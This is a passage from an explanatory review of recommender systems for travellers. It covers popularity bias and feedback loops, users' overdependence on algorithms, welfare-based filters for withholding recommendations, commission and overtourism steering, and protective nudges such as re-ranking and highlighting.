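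Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the app's own ranking produced the pattern. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes several other distortions in such records. Exposure bias makes a missing click ambiguous. A restaurant on the third page may have no taps because people disliked it or because they never saw it. Selection bias arises because people choose what to rate, so ratings are not a fair sample of opinions. With conformity bias, people shift their feedback toward the crowd's, much as a displayed rating can anchor a diner's own.

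De Pasquale and colleagues add that even perfect predictions would not entirely remove the problem, because a ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in attention. A restaurant that is slightly better on average can therefore get most of the visitors.

### Popular places in the data

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommenders to favour items that are already popular. In *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias*, Forster, Kopeinik and colleagues (2025) measured this bias by comparing the popularity of recommended places with that of places the same users had already visited. They grouped users by how popular their past places were and calculated a "popularity lift" for each group. A lift of 0 means the recommended places are as popular as those in the group's history, and a lift of 1 means they are twice as popular.

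The results below are for a standard algorithm that uses only records of which places each user visited. Accuracy here is nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the list includes places the user later checked in to, especially near the top.

| Users' past places | Lift, Foursquare | Accuracy, Foursquare | Lift, Yelp | Accuracy, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular (20% of users) | 4.33 | 0.040 | 1.77 | 0.019 |
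| Middle (60%) | 2.30 | 0.108 | 2.40 | 0.030 |
| Most popular (20%) | 1.23 | 0.166 | 1.05 | 0.065 |

On Foursquare, people who usually went to little-known places got recommendations that were more than five times as popular as those places. Their lists were a quarter as accurate as those for people with mainstream tastes. Every group, including the mainstream one, got recommendations for places more popular than the ones it had visited.

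Taking location into account did not reliably fix this. One location-aware method raised the lift for the niche group on Foursquare to 10.78, while another produced lists more obscure than users' histories but lost 89% of the accuracy. Forster and colleagues also tried calibration, which reorders the list to match each user's past mix of popular and obscure places. Its stronger form cut the average lift by 30% on Foursquare and 52% on Yelp, but also reduced accuracy by 13% and 20%, respectively. However, this accuracy test counts a recommendation as wrong if the user didn't visit the place, even if they would have loved it.

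Popularity averages over many people and their circumstances, so a popular place is often good but may not suit a particular visitor. Popularity bias does no harm to a visitor who would have liked the famous restaurant best. But Restaurant A may be famous because it delights people who live nearby, which is of limited use to a traveller 40 minutes away.

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, isolated the effect of the feedback loop. They simulated 4,000 residents in each of Boston, San Francisco and Detroit and 8,000 in Chicago, with trip times taken from real GPS records. A recommender suggested where to go on each food trip, within limits on distance and venue capacity. They compared a recommender trained once on real visits with one retrained every week on the previous four months of visits, including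 those it had caused.

After about three years, 5% to 30% of food venues had no recent visits from the simulated residents when the recommender was trained only once, compared with 21% to 71% when it was retrained weekly. Depending on the city and algorithm, retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the unvisited venues. A venue with no visits for four months dropped out of the training data, and the system then stopped recommending it.

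In the main runs, residents followed every recommendation, so the percentages probably overstate what would happen in a real city. The simulation shows that a good but little-visited restaurant can drop out of the recommendations even if no one disliked it, but it doesn't measure how much anyone enjoyed a meal.

The usual accuracy test would not detect this, because it scores an algorithm once, on visits people made without its recommendations. In all four cities, the test favoured an algorithm that suggested the places a person already visited most. When Weng and colleagues boosted less popular venues in Boston, accuracy fell by less than 15%, while the number of unvisited venues, which the test does not measure, fell by 54% to 75%.

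Recommenders can improve without concentrating visits on a few famous places. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models a system that recommends the popular title when it fails to identify what a particular user would like best. As the system becomes more precise, it directs more people to their own best title. This suggests that popularity bias comes partly from poor information, which is a particular problem for travel apps.

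### Why users don't correct the system

Experiments show that users often follow bad suggestions, when ignoring them could break the loop. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani asked 157 people to choose one of six portable chargers. Two were inferior copies of two others, with a higher price or less capacity and no compensating advantage. Participants first answered questions about their habits, supposedly so that an algorithm could find a suitable charger, but the experimenters decided at random whether to recommend the good chargers or the inferior copies. Without a recommendation, 9.1% of participants chose an inferior copy. When the system recommended the inferior copies, 49% did, even though the better versions were on the same screen.

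Inattention explains little of why people follow bad recommendations. In an experiment with headphones, some participants made a choice before they saw the recommendation. Among those who later received a bad recommendation, 77% initially chose the better version of the recommended pair, but only 60% chose it after seeing the recommendation. Another experiment, with 533 people, showed that listing two attributes of each charger instead of nine made the choice easier but did not protect people from bad recommendations. Overall, 45% chose an inferior charger when the system recommended it, compared with 6.3% when there was no recommendation.

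Banker and Khetani argue that people defer to an algorithm when they think it knows more about the products than they do. In a small experiment on medical treatments, participants with little practice at making the choice picked the inferior option 21% of the time when the algorithm sounded highly developed and 4% when it sounded like an early prototype. Participants who had first compared all the options in pairs showed no such difference. A visitor to an unfamiliar city is in much the same position as the participants with little practice.

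Most of these choices were hypothetical, so people had little to lose by following the advice. The results also differ from those of the film experiments by Mousavi and colleagues, where decoys in personalised lists backfired. People evidently reject some of an algorithm's suggestions, but they accept enough of them that a bad recommendation can be worse than none.

People also find it hard to recognise a poor recommender when they use it repeatedly for real money. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reports an experiment in which 284 people in the United States chose from lists of lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10. The lotteries stood in for products with mixed reviews, which may delight or disappoint a buyer. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk to estimate how much each lottery was worth to them. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by that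 value. The other also favoured lotteries cheap for the platform to provide.

With the platform-friendly ranking, a person who was neutral about risk chose lotteries with an expected value about $0.70 lower than the roughly $6 under the user-friendly ranking. Participants partly adapted by taking the top option less often, 21.3% of the time compared with 44.6% under the user-friendly ranking, but they spent about 18 seconds on each choice with either ranking.

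Schleef then gave participants $1, which they could keep or spend on a better chance of getting their preferred algorithm for the final rounds. Schleef had set the price so high that spending nothing was the most profitable choice for everyone. Participants still spent an average of $0.14 on the user-friendly algorithm, and the amount each person spent had little to do with how much they stood to gain from it. They had some sense that one algorithm was better but no reliable idea of how much better.

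### Recommending only when it is likely to help

Since past choices can mislead the system and users don't reliably catch its errors, the system could check each recommendation before making it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose two ways to do this for places. Both use net utility, the benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there:

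U = V − C + e

V is the benefit, which depends on how well the place matches the person's tastes. C combines travel time, valued according to the person's income and dislike of travelling, with the cost of fuel and parking. The random term e covers whatever the model leaves out. Uğurel and Yabe argue that ordinary recommenders optimise for signals related to V but largely ignore C. Some consider distance, but straight-line distance is a crude measure of what a trip costs a particular person.

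The **positive-utility rule** allows the system to recommend place k only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the trip:

Pr(Uₖ ≥ 0) ≥ α

The designer chooses the threshold α. The **regret rule** compares the place with the best alternative j:

Rₖ = maxⱼ Uⱼ − Uₖ, and the system recommends k only if E(Rₖ) ≤ ε

Here E(Rₖ) is the expected regret, given the system's information about the user, and ε is the most regret the designer will tolerate. Under either rule, the system removes the places that fail and recommends the remaining place with the highest ordinary score. If no place passes, it makes no recommendation and the user chooses alone.

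The three restaurants show how much the threshold matters. The last column below assumes that the app's estimates of net utility are correct on average and that their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| Restaurant | Average rating | Net utility | Regret if recommended | Chance that net utility is at least 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 77% |
| B | 4.4 | 6 | 0 | 93% |
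| C | 4.5 | −1 | 7 | 40% |

With no rule, an app that sorts by rating recommends A to the traveller, with a regret of 3. A positive-utility threshold of 60% removes C, but the app still recommends A because it has the highest rating. At 80%, only B passes. At 95%, no option passes, so the app recommends nothing. If we ignore the uncertainty, a regret tolerance of 4 would still let the app recommend A, while a tolerance of 2 would leave only B.

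The positive-utility rule protects people from outings that are worse than not going, but not from a decent outing that takes the place of a much better one, as restaurant A does. The regret rule is designed to catch such cases.

A stricter filter removes more bad recommendations but leaves people to choose alone more often. Suppose travellers average 2 points an evening when they choose alone and 3.5 with an unfiltered recommender. A moderate filter makes a recommendation on 80% of evenings, worth 4.5 points each, for an average of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.0. A strict filter makes one on only 40% of evenings. Even if those recommendations are worth 5 points each, the average is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, lower than with no filter. Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under their assumptions, exactly one level of strictness is best.

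They describe the regret rule as a comparison with the best activity users would have found on their own, but the formula compares with the best of all available activities. The difference matters if the traveller would otherwise have gone to C. Recommending A would then make the evening 4 points better than without the app, but the formula would still give a regret of 3 because B was available. Comparing with what users would have done alone shows whether the app did harm, while comparing with the best option shows how much better it could have done.

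An appendix gives a third version, which compares a place's estimated net utility only with that of the other candidates the system would have shown. The candidate with the highest estimate always has zero regret and therefore passes, so the rule alone could never stop the system from making a recommendation.

### A test on simulated travellers

Uğurel and Yabe used a simulation because nobody can observe the same evening both with and without a recommendation. Its 250 agents lived in a city laid out as an 18-by-18 grid. Each commuted to work and then chose a leisure activity, such as a restaurant meal, live music or a museum. Agents differed in income, personality, trust in platforms and how they made decisions. Some looked for the highest utility, for example, while others took the first acceptable option or repeated their last choice. All of them drove, so crowded roads made trips more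 costly.

The standard recommenders imitated Google Maps and popularity-based services such as OpenTable. They learned from the agents' feedback for 59 days. The results are from day 60 and are averaged over five runs with different random seeds. An "oracle" recommender that knew every agent's true preferences served as a comparison.

| Condition | Mean net utility | Trips with negative utility | Agents worse off than with no recommender | Agents better off |
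|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Positive-utility rule, α = 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Regret rule, ε = 0.94 | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% | 53.4% |

The standard recommender did much worse than both rules, and it left almost as many agents worse off as better off. Its average gain over no recommender, 0.037, was smaller than the standard deviation of its results across the five runs, 0.053.

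Uğurel and Yabe write that their rules close roughly two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle, and reduce the share of harmed agents by roughly 30%. Their tables give smaller figures, even for the regret rule, which did best:

- Gap closed: (0.242 − 0.089) / (0.377 − 0.089) = 53%
- Reduction in share harmed: (39.7 − 31.3) / 39.7 = 21%

The regret rule still looks good by these figures. Even the oracle, which knew agents' preferences perfectly, left 27.8% of them worse off, partly because it did not account for congestion. The oracle reduced the share of harmed agents by 11.9 percentage points, and the regret rule reduced it by 8.4. But among agents still harmed under the regret rule, the average loss fell by only 9%.

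Agents who looked for the highest utility did worse with the standard recommender than without one. This makes sense, since a careful chooser has less to gain from advice and more to lose by following it. The rules helped most when agents settled for the first acceptable option or gave extra weight to losses.

The filter worked best with a loose tolerance of 0.94, the 95th percentile of expected regret under the standard recommender. Tighter limits lowered average utility because agents had to choose alone more often. At this tolerance, the system withheld a recommendation 45.4% of the time, but the standard recommender also withheld one 33.2% of the time, so the filter can't explain all of the withheld recommendations. Under the positive-utility rule, average utility peaked at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, although the proof implies a single peak. The dip between them could be noise, since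 there were only five runs.

### What synthetic agents cannot show

The ranking of the conditions stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different settings, but all of those checks used the same model of human behaviour. Uğurel and Yabe wrote the formula for how much an agent enjoys an outing, and the rules estimate net utility with a formula of the same general form. How much a person enjoys a real dinner also depends on things that neither formula includes, such as the company and the atmosphere.

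The simulated system also gets unusually good feedback. After an agent follows a recommendation, the system receives a satisfaction score and the time and cost of the trip. Few apps collect this much data, and a first-time user has no history. The positive-utility rule is unreliable when data is scarce. As uncertainty grows, every estimated probability moves towards 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 blocks most places and a threshold of 0.3 lets most of them through, whatever their quality.

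People might also react differently from simulated agents when they get no recommendation. A simulated agent then picks a place based on its own preferences and the distance. A person who opens a restaurant app will still see a map or a list in some order, where position influences the choice, or will switch to another app that does make recommendations. They might trust the first app more for not recommending anything, or decide that it is useless. The simulation cannot show which reaction would occur.

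Even so, making no recommendation is worth considering as a third remedy, alongside nudging and transparent communication. In the charger experiments, people chose far better with no recommendation than with a bad one. Withholding recommendations could also weaken the feedback loop, because it would give the system some data on choices that its recommendations did not influence.

A system can also withhold some recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) presents a method that uses conformal risk control, a statistical technique, to keep the share of unwanted items below a chosen limit. It can be added to any recommender, but designers have to weigh a stricter limit against a shorter, less useful list. The method also relies on users to report what they don't want, which is less practical for restaurants because a traveller can report a disappointing one only after visiting it.

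## Steering travellers for the sake of platforms, businesses and residents

Uğurel and Yabe simulated filters for an app whose operator wants the traveller to have the best possible evening. A real operator also has to satisfy restaurants that want to fill their tables, a platform that wants its commission, and residents of the old town who may want fewer visitors. Travellers cannot tell from a "top pick" badge whose interests it serves.

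Balakrishnan and Wörndl, in *Multistakeholder Recommender Systems in Tourism*, divide the parties into four groups: users, providers such as hotels and airlines, the "system" (the booking site or app), and society, which includes city councils and park authorities. A good booking can benefit all four, but sometimes one group gains at another's expense. People also return to travel platforms less often than to music platforms. Balakrishnan and Wörndl point out that a platform that finds someone the perfect holiday loses that customer until the next trip. Infrequent use also gives a platform less reason to worry about one poor dinner, since a visitor with a single evening in the city may never open the restaurant app again.

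### How a commission changes the order

Suppose the restaurant app includes its own earnings in the ranking:

score = relevance + w × commission

Relevance is the app's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how well a restaurant suits the traveller. Commission is the share of the bill that the restaurant pays the platform. The operator chooses the weight w. Restaurant A has a relevance of 0.76 and pays 20%, while B has a relevance of 0.80 and pays 10%.

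| Weight w | Score for A | Score for B | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.80 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | B |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.86 | A |

A overtakes B once w exceeds 0.4, which is the gap in relevance (0.04) divided by the gap in commission (0.10). A small weight therefore changes the order only among restaurants that the app scores almost equally, but these may still differ in value to the traveller. In the running example, B is worth 6 points to this traveller and A only 3, but an app that ignores the journey and has no history for the user can't detect most of that difference. The less information an app has about its users, the closer together its estimates tend to be, and the smaller the commission needed to change their order.

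The earlier click example, with 1,000 users, shows why an operator might want a higher weight. Suppose every tap leads to a booking and all the bills are the same size. With A first, 300 people book A and 200 book B, so the platform earns 300 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.10 = 80 times the value of one bill. With B first, it earns 150 × 0.20 + 400 × 0.10 = 70 times that value. The platform earns 14% more by putting A first, even though it gets 50 fewer bookings and sends more people to the restaurant that users generally find less attractive.

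Balakrishnan and Wörndl write that most travel sites have a separate sort order for "recommended" items or "top picks". They say operators choose these items based on past data or on what providers give them in return, usually commissions or special deals. Their study didn't test this by examining how any live site ranks its results. An outsider would find that hard to do, because a hotel that pays a high commission may also come first on merit. To separate the effect of commissions from that of merit, a researcher would need to know both the commissions and the platform's own relevance estimates.

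Some sites use criteria that users can check. On the site that Rafai and colleagues studied, for example, anyone could confirm which flights were the cheapest and the fastest. According to Balakrishnan and Wörndl, Airbnb earns commissions on bookings and displays its most popular listings prominently. A platform that takes the same percentage of every sale has some reason to show people what they will want to book, as in Greminger's hotel simulations. A platform's interests conflict more with the traveller's when some places pay a higher percentage than others.

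### An experiment that tracked real holidaymakers

Cities and regions also steer visitors, often to reduce crowding. *Modeling Sustainable City Trips* (2024) names Venice, Barcelona, Rome and Dubrovnik as cities where overtourism threatens historic sites and makes affordable housing scarce. Recommenders can add to the crowding. Ricci writes in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good* that in Verona, most recommenders would send tourists at one particular sight to the same next stop on any sunny day, and to a different one if it rained.

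Mitas and Klijs argue in *Tourists go to the place they know* (2025) that overtourism is mostly a problem of information. Tourists crowd the canals of the Dutch village of Giethoorn, but most have never heard of Blokzijl, an equally photogenic but quiet place 15 minutes' drive away. In 2021, their team tested whether better information would change where people went. They recruited 155 people with bookings at ten large campgrounds in the province of Overijssel and randomly assigned each to receive tips about either heavily visited or lesser-known attractions. The tips came either through a map app or from Travel With Zoey, a WhatsApp service that combines AI with human advisers. Participants filled in daily questionnaires, and software tracked their movements by GPS.

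People who received tips about lesser-known attractions were about twice as likely to be near those places as the other group, and 20% as likely to be near the busy ones. Both groups rated their holidays equally highly. Participants used Zoey more than the map and rated it higher, at 7.5 compared with 5.5.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey, because people actually made the trips. But the participants had volunteered to receive advice, so Mitas and Klijs expect the effect on tourists in general to be somewhat weaker. The first half of the experiment also took place during a strict pandemic lockdown and very bad weather, when campers were short of ideas. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the researchers could have failed to detect a modest difference in enjoyment. The ratings also don't measure what people unknowingly missed.

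*Tell Me Where to Go*, the journal article on the experiment, calls the two kinds of tips "popularity-driven" and "policy-driven". The second name makes the policy aim clear, but a camper who asks a friendly WhatsApp adviser for ideas may assume that the only aim is a good day out, when the places are also chosen to spread visitors as a matter of policy.

Businesses may object to this kind of steering. Mitas and Klijs quote an anonymous tourist office manager saying that stakeholders phone immediately if the office drops the "big hitters" from its brochures. When news spread that the experiment might be repeated in Amsterdam, worried attractions contacted local policymakers. The trade outlet Travel Tomorrow described the plans for Amsterdam and Copenhagen as an attempt to "hide" some of the main sights. A famous museum may still lose customers if the tips leave it out, even though visitors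 can easily find it without help.

### Labels, banners and decoys

Most studies of greener or less crowded travel measure people's opinions of an interface. In *A User Interface Study on Sustainable City Trip Recommendations* (Banerjee, Mahmudov and Wörndl, 2024), 200 Europeans with an interest in travel looked at mock-ups of an app for choosing a city break. Each city had colour-coded labels for its popularity, how crowded it would be that month and the emissions from getting there by train, car or plane. An overall score combined the three, and the app listed the greenest city first. Participants rated how much each feature helped them make a sustainable choice, from "not helpful" to "extremely helpful".

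| Feature | Rated at least "helpful" | Rated "very" or "extremely" helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions by type of transport | 48% | 22% |
| Popularity of the city | 68% | 38% |
| Crowding in that month | 74% | 48% |
| Badges such as "hidden gem" | 63% | 36% |
| Colour-coded overall score | 86% | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the labels significantly influence users towards lower-carbon options, but their data don't show this, because nobody chose a trip and the study had no version without labels for comparison. The rating scale also had four degrees of helpfulness and only one option for a label that didn't help. The ranking of the labels is more informative. Participants rated the crowding label, which also tells travellers something about their own comfort, as more helpful than the label for emissions, which mostly affect other people.

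*SmartSustain Recommender System* (Banerjee, Aksoy and Wörndl, 2025) describes a later web app that steers people more actively. When someone selects a high-emission trip, a banner suggests a greener city that also matches their interests. People who choose a low-emission trip see how much CO₂ they have saved, expressed in trees. Of the 21 people who tried the app, half rated it highly effective at promoting eco-friendly choices and none rated it ineffective. But these were opinions after a short trial, and there is no record of whether the banners changed anyone's plans.

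Mauro, Scarpinati and colleagues (2024), in *Point-of-Interest Recommender Systems*, designed a guide to Piedmont, in north-west Italy, that divides places matching the user's interests into two lists. The first has places the user can reach by sustainable transport, and the second has places they can't. The guide shows both lists and gives the journey time for each place in the first. It was an early prototype that Mauro and colleagues had not yet tested on users.

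Decoys can serve public ends too. Chvirova, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoy Effect in Recommender Systems*, used focus-group experiments to test whether a decoy could move visitors to a different place or a different time. To see how the second might work, imagine a museum that sells three kinds of ticket:

| Entry time | Price | Time before closing |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 (crowded) | €20 | 7 hours |
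| 15:00 (quiet) | €14 | 3 hours |
| 16:30 (decoy) | €14 | 1.5 hours |

The 15:00 ticket is clearly better than the 16:30 one, which costs the same but gives half the time. The 11:00 ticket costs more, so it isn't clearly better than the 16:30 one. Offering the 16:30 ticket might therefore make the 15:00 one look like a bargain and draw people away from the morning crowds.

Chvirova and colleagues found that decoys effectively redirected participants to less crowded destinations, and worked better for changing the place than the time. But participants' preferences and past experience often mattered more than the nudge. Participants also made these choices in a focus group rather than on real trips, and the decoy on the live flight site had no detectable effect. Rafai and colleagues cite experiments with copies of real shopping sites, including one that offered restaurant menus, that suggest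 decoys could work online, although the participants knew they were in an experiment. A researcher can invent a suitable decoy, but a travel guide has to find a real place or time slot that is worse in the way a decoy needs to be.

Even if the 16:30 decoy ticket led travellers to choose 15:00 over 11:00, it would give them no added reason to prefer that time, whereas a crowding label gives them a fact that might matter to their visit.

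### Simulated tourists

Simulations can test what happens when a recommender weighs the interests of tourists and residents together. Ricci presents work with Pavel Merinov in which a recommender scores each place as:

score = (1 − λ) × u + λ × v

Here u is the estimated value of the place to the tourist, and v is positive if the place isn't overcrowded and zero if it is. At λ = 0 only the tourist's interests count, and at λ = 1 only the destination's. The simulated tourists know about only some of the city's sights. They can learn about a new place from a recommendation, but they visit it only if it appeals to them more than the alternatives they know.

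This limited knowledge allows both sides to gain. When tourists know only the famous sights, the system can look for uncrowded places that they would like but have never heard of.

Merinov and Ricci ran the simulation with records from Rome, Florence and Istanbul, and found a range of λ that benefited both sides in each city. In Rome, with three past visits per tourist to learn from and λ at 0.38, visits to uncrowded places rose by 7% and tourists did as well as they would have with no recommender. Crowding fell at most of the busiest central sights, although a few popular ones gained visitors. The possible benefits were smaller in Florence, where either side could gain only 2% to 3% without making the other worse off.

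Leaving tourists no worse off than without a recommender is a modest standard. In Rome, a different setting would have made tourists 7% better off and left the destination as well off as before. At λ = 0.38, the city receives the whole benefit of the recommender, including the part tourists could have had. Tourists might consider this a fair contribution to the city, but they can't agree to it if the app presents the suggestions only as the best ones for them.

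A second set of simulations, based on tourist card records, compared a recommender that avoided crowded sights with one that favoured popular ones. In Verona, avoiding crowds gave the simulated tourists better visits. In Brixen, a small town in the Italian Alps, both recommenders sent tourists to places that suited them better, but neither reduced the harm from crowding. A city would therefore need to test such a system on its own sights and visitors before relying on it.

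These simulations involved no actual travel. Ricci cautions that it's hard to know which places real users are aware of, and that the interface and decision biases such as the decoy effect can change how attractive a place seems. He also cites research showing that exposing people to more diverse options doesn't necessarily make their choices more diverse. The Overijssel experiment is encouraging on this point because people did go to the unfamiliar places.

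### When the quieter place is better for the traveller

Suppose a visitor would get 9 points of enjoyment from a famous museum if it were empty and 7 from a lesser-known one. The city would like the app to recommend the lesser-known one. If queues and crowds take 4 points off a visit to the famous museum, the visitor gains 2 points by following the advice. If they take off only 1, the visitor loses a point. The same recommendation can therefore help visitors on a Saturday in August but leave them worse off on a wet Tuesday in November, when the famous museum is less crowded.

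The benefit to the traveller depends on how much they dislike crowds and how well the alternative replaces the original. Someone who wants a pretty harbour may be just as happy in Enkhuizen as in crowded Volendam (the other pair of Dutch towns in Mitas and Klijs), but someone who has saved for years to see the Sistine Chapel will not accept another chapel. Past visits don't reliably show whether a traveller would accept the alternative, so an app may have to ask.

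The effect of a recommendation also depends on how many other people receive it. If an app sends everyone to the same quiet museum, the museum will become crowded. Mitas and Klijs add that lesser-known places may lack the facilities for more visitors, so promoting a peaceful footpath could wear it out and fill the nearby streets with parked cars.

Lower emissions are less likely to make the trip itself better. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge in the SmartSustain paper that a greener option may cost more, take longer or match the traveller's interests less well. Some people will enjoy a train journey or feel good about the choice, but for others, only third parties benefit. Calling such a trip simply the "best match" would mislead them, while saying "40 minutes longer, with half the emissions" would let them decide whether it's worth it.

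The app could limit how much visitors lose by combining the city's aims with Uğurel and Yabe's regret rule. It would first remove every place whose expected regret exceeds a set limit, then favour the least crowded of the rest. With a limit of 1 point, it would recommend the quiet museum when the famous one is very crowded, and also when the visitor would lose no more than a point by going to the quiet one. The operator would still have to decide how large a loss is acceptable, and could tell users the limit.

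### Whether travellers accept being steered for others

Balakrishnan and Wörndl asked 101 people, recruited online, to imagine booking a central, cheap and well-rated Airbnb in Amsterdam. Each person then rated four lists without being told whose interests each list was meant to serve.

| Whose interests | How the researchers made the list | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Closest to the centre, then by price and rating | Over 64% |
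| Hosts | Sorted by price per square foot | About 37% |
| City | No listings in the busiest central neighbourhoods | 46% |
| Platform | Sorted by reviews, as a sign of frequent bookings | Just under 60% |

People's approval evidently depended on what they had to give up for the other parties' interests. Approval fell sharply for the hosts' list, which was expensive. Opinion was divided on the city's list, which received more negative ratings than either of the first two, because its rooms were cheaper but far from the centre. The platform's list did well, but it was based on the assumption that the platform benefits from showing popular listings. A list sorted by commission might have been much less welcome.

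In the survey that followed, 82 of the 101 participants agreed that a recommender should tell them when it considers other parties' interests, and 76 agreed that it should put their own needs first. Seventy-four accepted that "other factors" would sometimes give them results that didn't perfectly match their requirements. Balakrishnan and Wörndl conclude that users will accept benefits to others as long as the system still meets their main needs and explains the change of focus.

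The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks. "Other factors" could include bad weather or a fully booked hotel, so people who agreed with that statement may not accept a ranking that favours hosts or the platform. The researchers also asked whether knowing the reasons behind the lists would have affected people's choices, but the paper doesn't report the answers. A direct test would be to show the city's list to two groups, explain its purpose to only one, and compare their ratings.

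This kind of steering may be especially difficult on holidays. Cooper (2022) notes in *Do Tourists Like Nudges?* that surveys have found broad support for nudges in many cultures, but she knew of no studies of whether tourists approve of them. She suggests they might not, because people see a holiday as a time to indulge without guilt, and because nudges aimed at tourists often benefit local residents, with whom visitors may feel little connection. In general, people prefer nudges that give them information to think about over ones that work through habit or intuition, such as a carbon offset that an airline adds to the booking by default.

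Tourists respond to some nudges that benefit others. In a hotel experiment Cooper describes, towel reuse rose by 40% when guests promised at check-in to reuse their towels and wore a pin to show it. Smaller plates at a hotel buffet cut food waste by 20%. In another experiment, offering guests a free drink if they skipped room cleaning worked much better than telling them about its environmental impact, though the drink is a small payment and so only loosely fits the definition of a nudge. These results don't show whether guests approved of the nudges, and reusing a towel is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a famous sight.

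Another approach is to let travellers decide how much weight to give other people's interests. *User Experience in Sustainable Tourism* presents a prototype guide in which users set the importance of crowd levels, weather, air quality and distance. The guide ranks places on each of the four and combines the rankings, and a chat assistant based on GPT-3.5 explains the result. The user study had only 13 participants, too few to show how many travellers would accept a longer journey to reach a quieter place. But visitors who set the weights know that crowding affects the ranking, and can lower its weight to see which places move up.

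## Nudges meant to protect the user: highlighting, re-ranking, hiding and warning

The tools that cities and platforms use to steer travellers can also protect them. An app could move restaurant B to the top of the list because it is the best choice for this traveller, or warn that restaurant A is 40 minutes away. Designers can choose from many such methods, but researchers have tested few of them in recommender systems.

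### Many mechanisms, few tests

Jesse and Jannach sort the 87 nudging mechanisms in their survey into four groups. About half change the information people see, for instance by rewording a description or making one attribute more prominent. Another 23 change the structure of the choice, such as the order of the options, the default or the effort an option takes. Eight help people carry out their own intentions, for example by reminding them of a goal. The remaining 11 are social and show what other people chose or who endorses an option.

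Only 18 of the 87 nudges had appeared in research on recommenders by the time of the survey, some of them only in mathematical models or proposals. Eleven studies measured what users did, and eight of them found that at least one nudge changed behaviour. Only two, both by the same researchers, looked at longer-term effects.

A nudge counted as effective if it moved people towards the designer's goal, whether or not that goal was good for them. One of the eight successes got people to click on the first item in a list, and another used decoys to sell an option the designer had chosen. Others were meant to protect users. For example, Turland and colleagues steered people towards more secure networks. Colouring the safer options had a significant effect. Changing the order had no significant effect on its own, but combining the two worked best.

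Jesse and Jannach also found that the literature identified an underlying psychological effect for only 22 of the 87 mechanisms. A designer who doesn't know which bias a protective nudge counters can't predict when it will stop helping. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) described research on exposing and reducing cognitive biases in recommenders as still in its early stages.

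The table lists the main protective designs by how much thought they require from the user, from least to most, with an example of each for the traveller with one free evening.

| Design | Bias it targets | What the traveller might see |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking or default | Choosing from the top of the list, or keeping whatever the app has selected | B in first place, or already in the itinerary |
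| Highlighting | Overlooking unfamiliar or less prominent options | A badge on B that reads "10 minutes away" |
| Hiding | Clicking on whatever is familiar or tempting | A grey box over A, with a "show" button |
| Warning label | Ignoring a drawback or an opposing view | A in full view, with the note "40 minutes away" |
| Prompt or boost | Deciding on one attribute, or on a few reviews | "Have you compared the journey times?" |

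### Re-ranking and defaults

Re-ranking helps people who look only at the first few options, and it requires no effort from them. But it depends entirely on the system's estimate of what each option is worth to the user. Suppose the app moves B above A because the journey to A takes 7 points off its value for most travellers. For a traveller who loves riding the tram along the river, the journey takes off only 2, so A is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points and B is still worth 6. If this traveller trusts the new order and chooses B, they lose 2 points because of the re-ranking, with no warning on the screen.

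Re-ranking to counter popularity bias has the same weakness. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that match recommendations to a user's past mix of tastes, describes a film study in which re-ranking increased recommendations of low-budget, non-blockbuster films. It suggests that the interface should explicitly tell users about this. In a music study, the 56 participants did perceive differences in popularity bias between algorithms when the researchers framed the bias as a mismatch with the listener's own habits.

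Designers can also weaken the influence of order without favouring any option. Jesse and Jannach summarise a study by Kammerer and Gerjets in which the order of a list affected which websites people chose and how long they spent on them. A grid layout greatly reduced these effects. A grid wouldn't help the traveller see that B is the better restaurant, but it also avoids the risk of promoting the wrong one.

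*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a longitudinal music study that used default playlists and visual cues to encourage people to explore. Exploration rose at first, and some of the change remained in users' profiles. Users can easily skip a default playlist, but if a travel app books an unwanted table by default, travellers who never check their itinerary could lose money.

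### Highlighting unfamiliar books and news

Highlighting leaves every option in place and draws attention to some of them. It doesn't always work. Jesse and Jannach cite an experiment by Köcher and colleagues in which marking one option as a recommendation did not make people choose it more often.

In February and March 2022, researchers tested highlighting with 1,064 users of Livros & Citações, a Brazilian book recommendation site. Participants installed an app, picked their favourite genres from a list of six and saw 24 recommended books. Every second book came from a genre they had not picked. For 520 participants, the app labelled each of these books. The other 544 saw books chosen in the same way, without labels.

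The labels were of four kinds. The first showed how many people had favourited the book that day, and the second showed the percentage of readers who liked it. The third reported a success, such as an upcoming Netflix adaptation, and the fourth named a famous person, such as Stephen King, who recommended the book.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading list from unfamiliar genres | About 30% | About 36% |
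| Detail pages opened per user | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Average time spent choosing | 252 seconds | 331 seconds |

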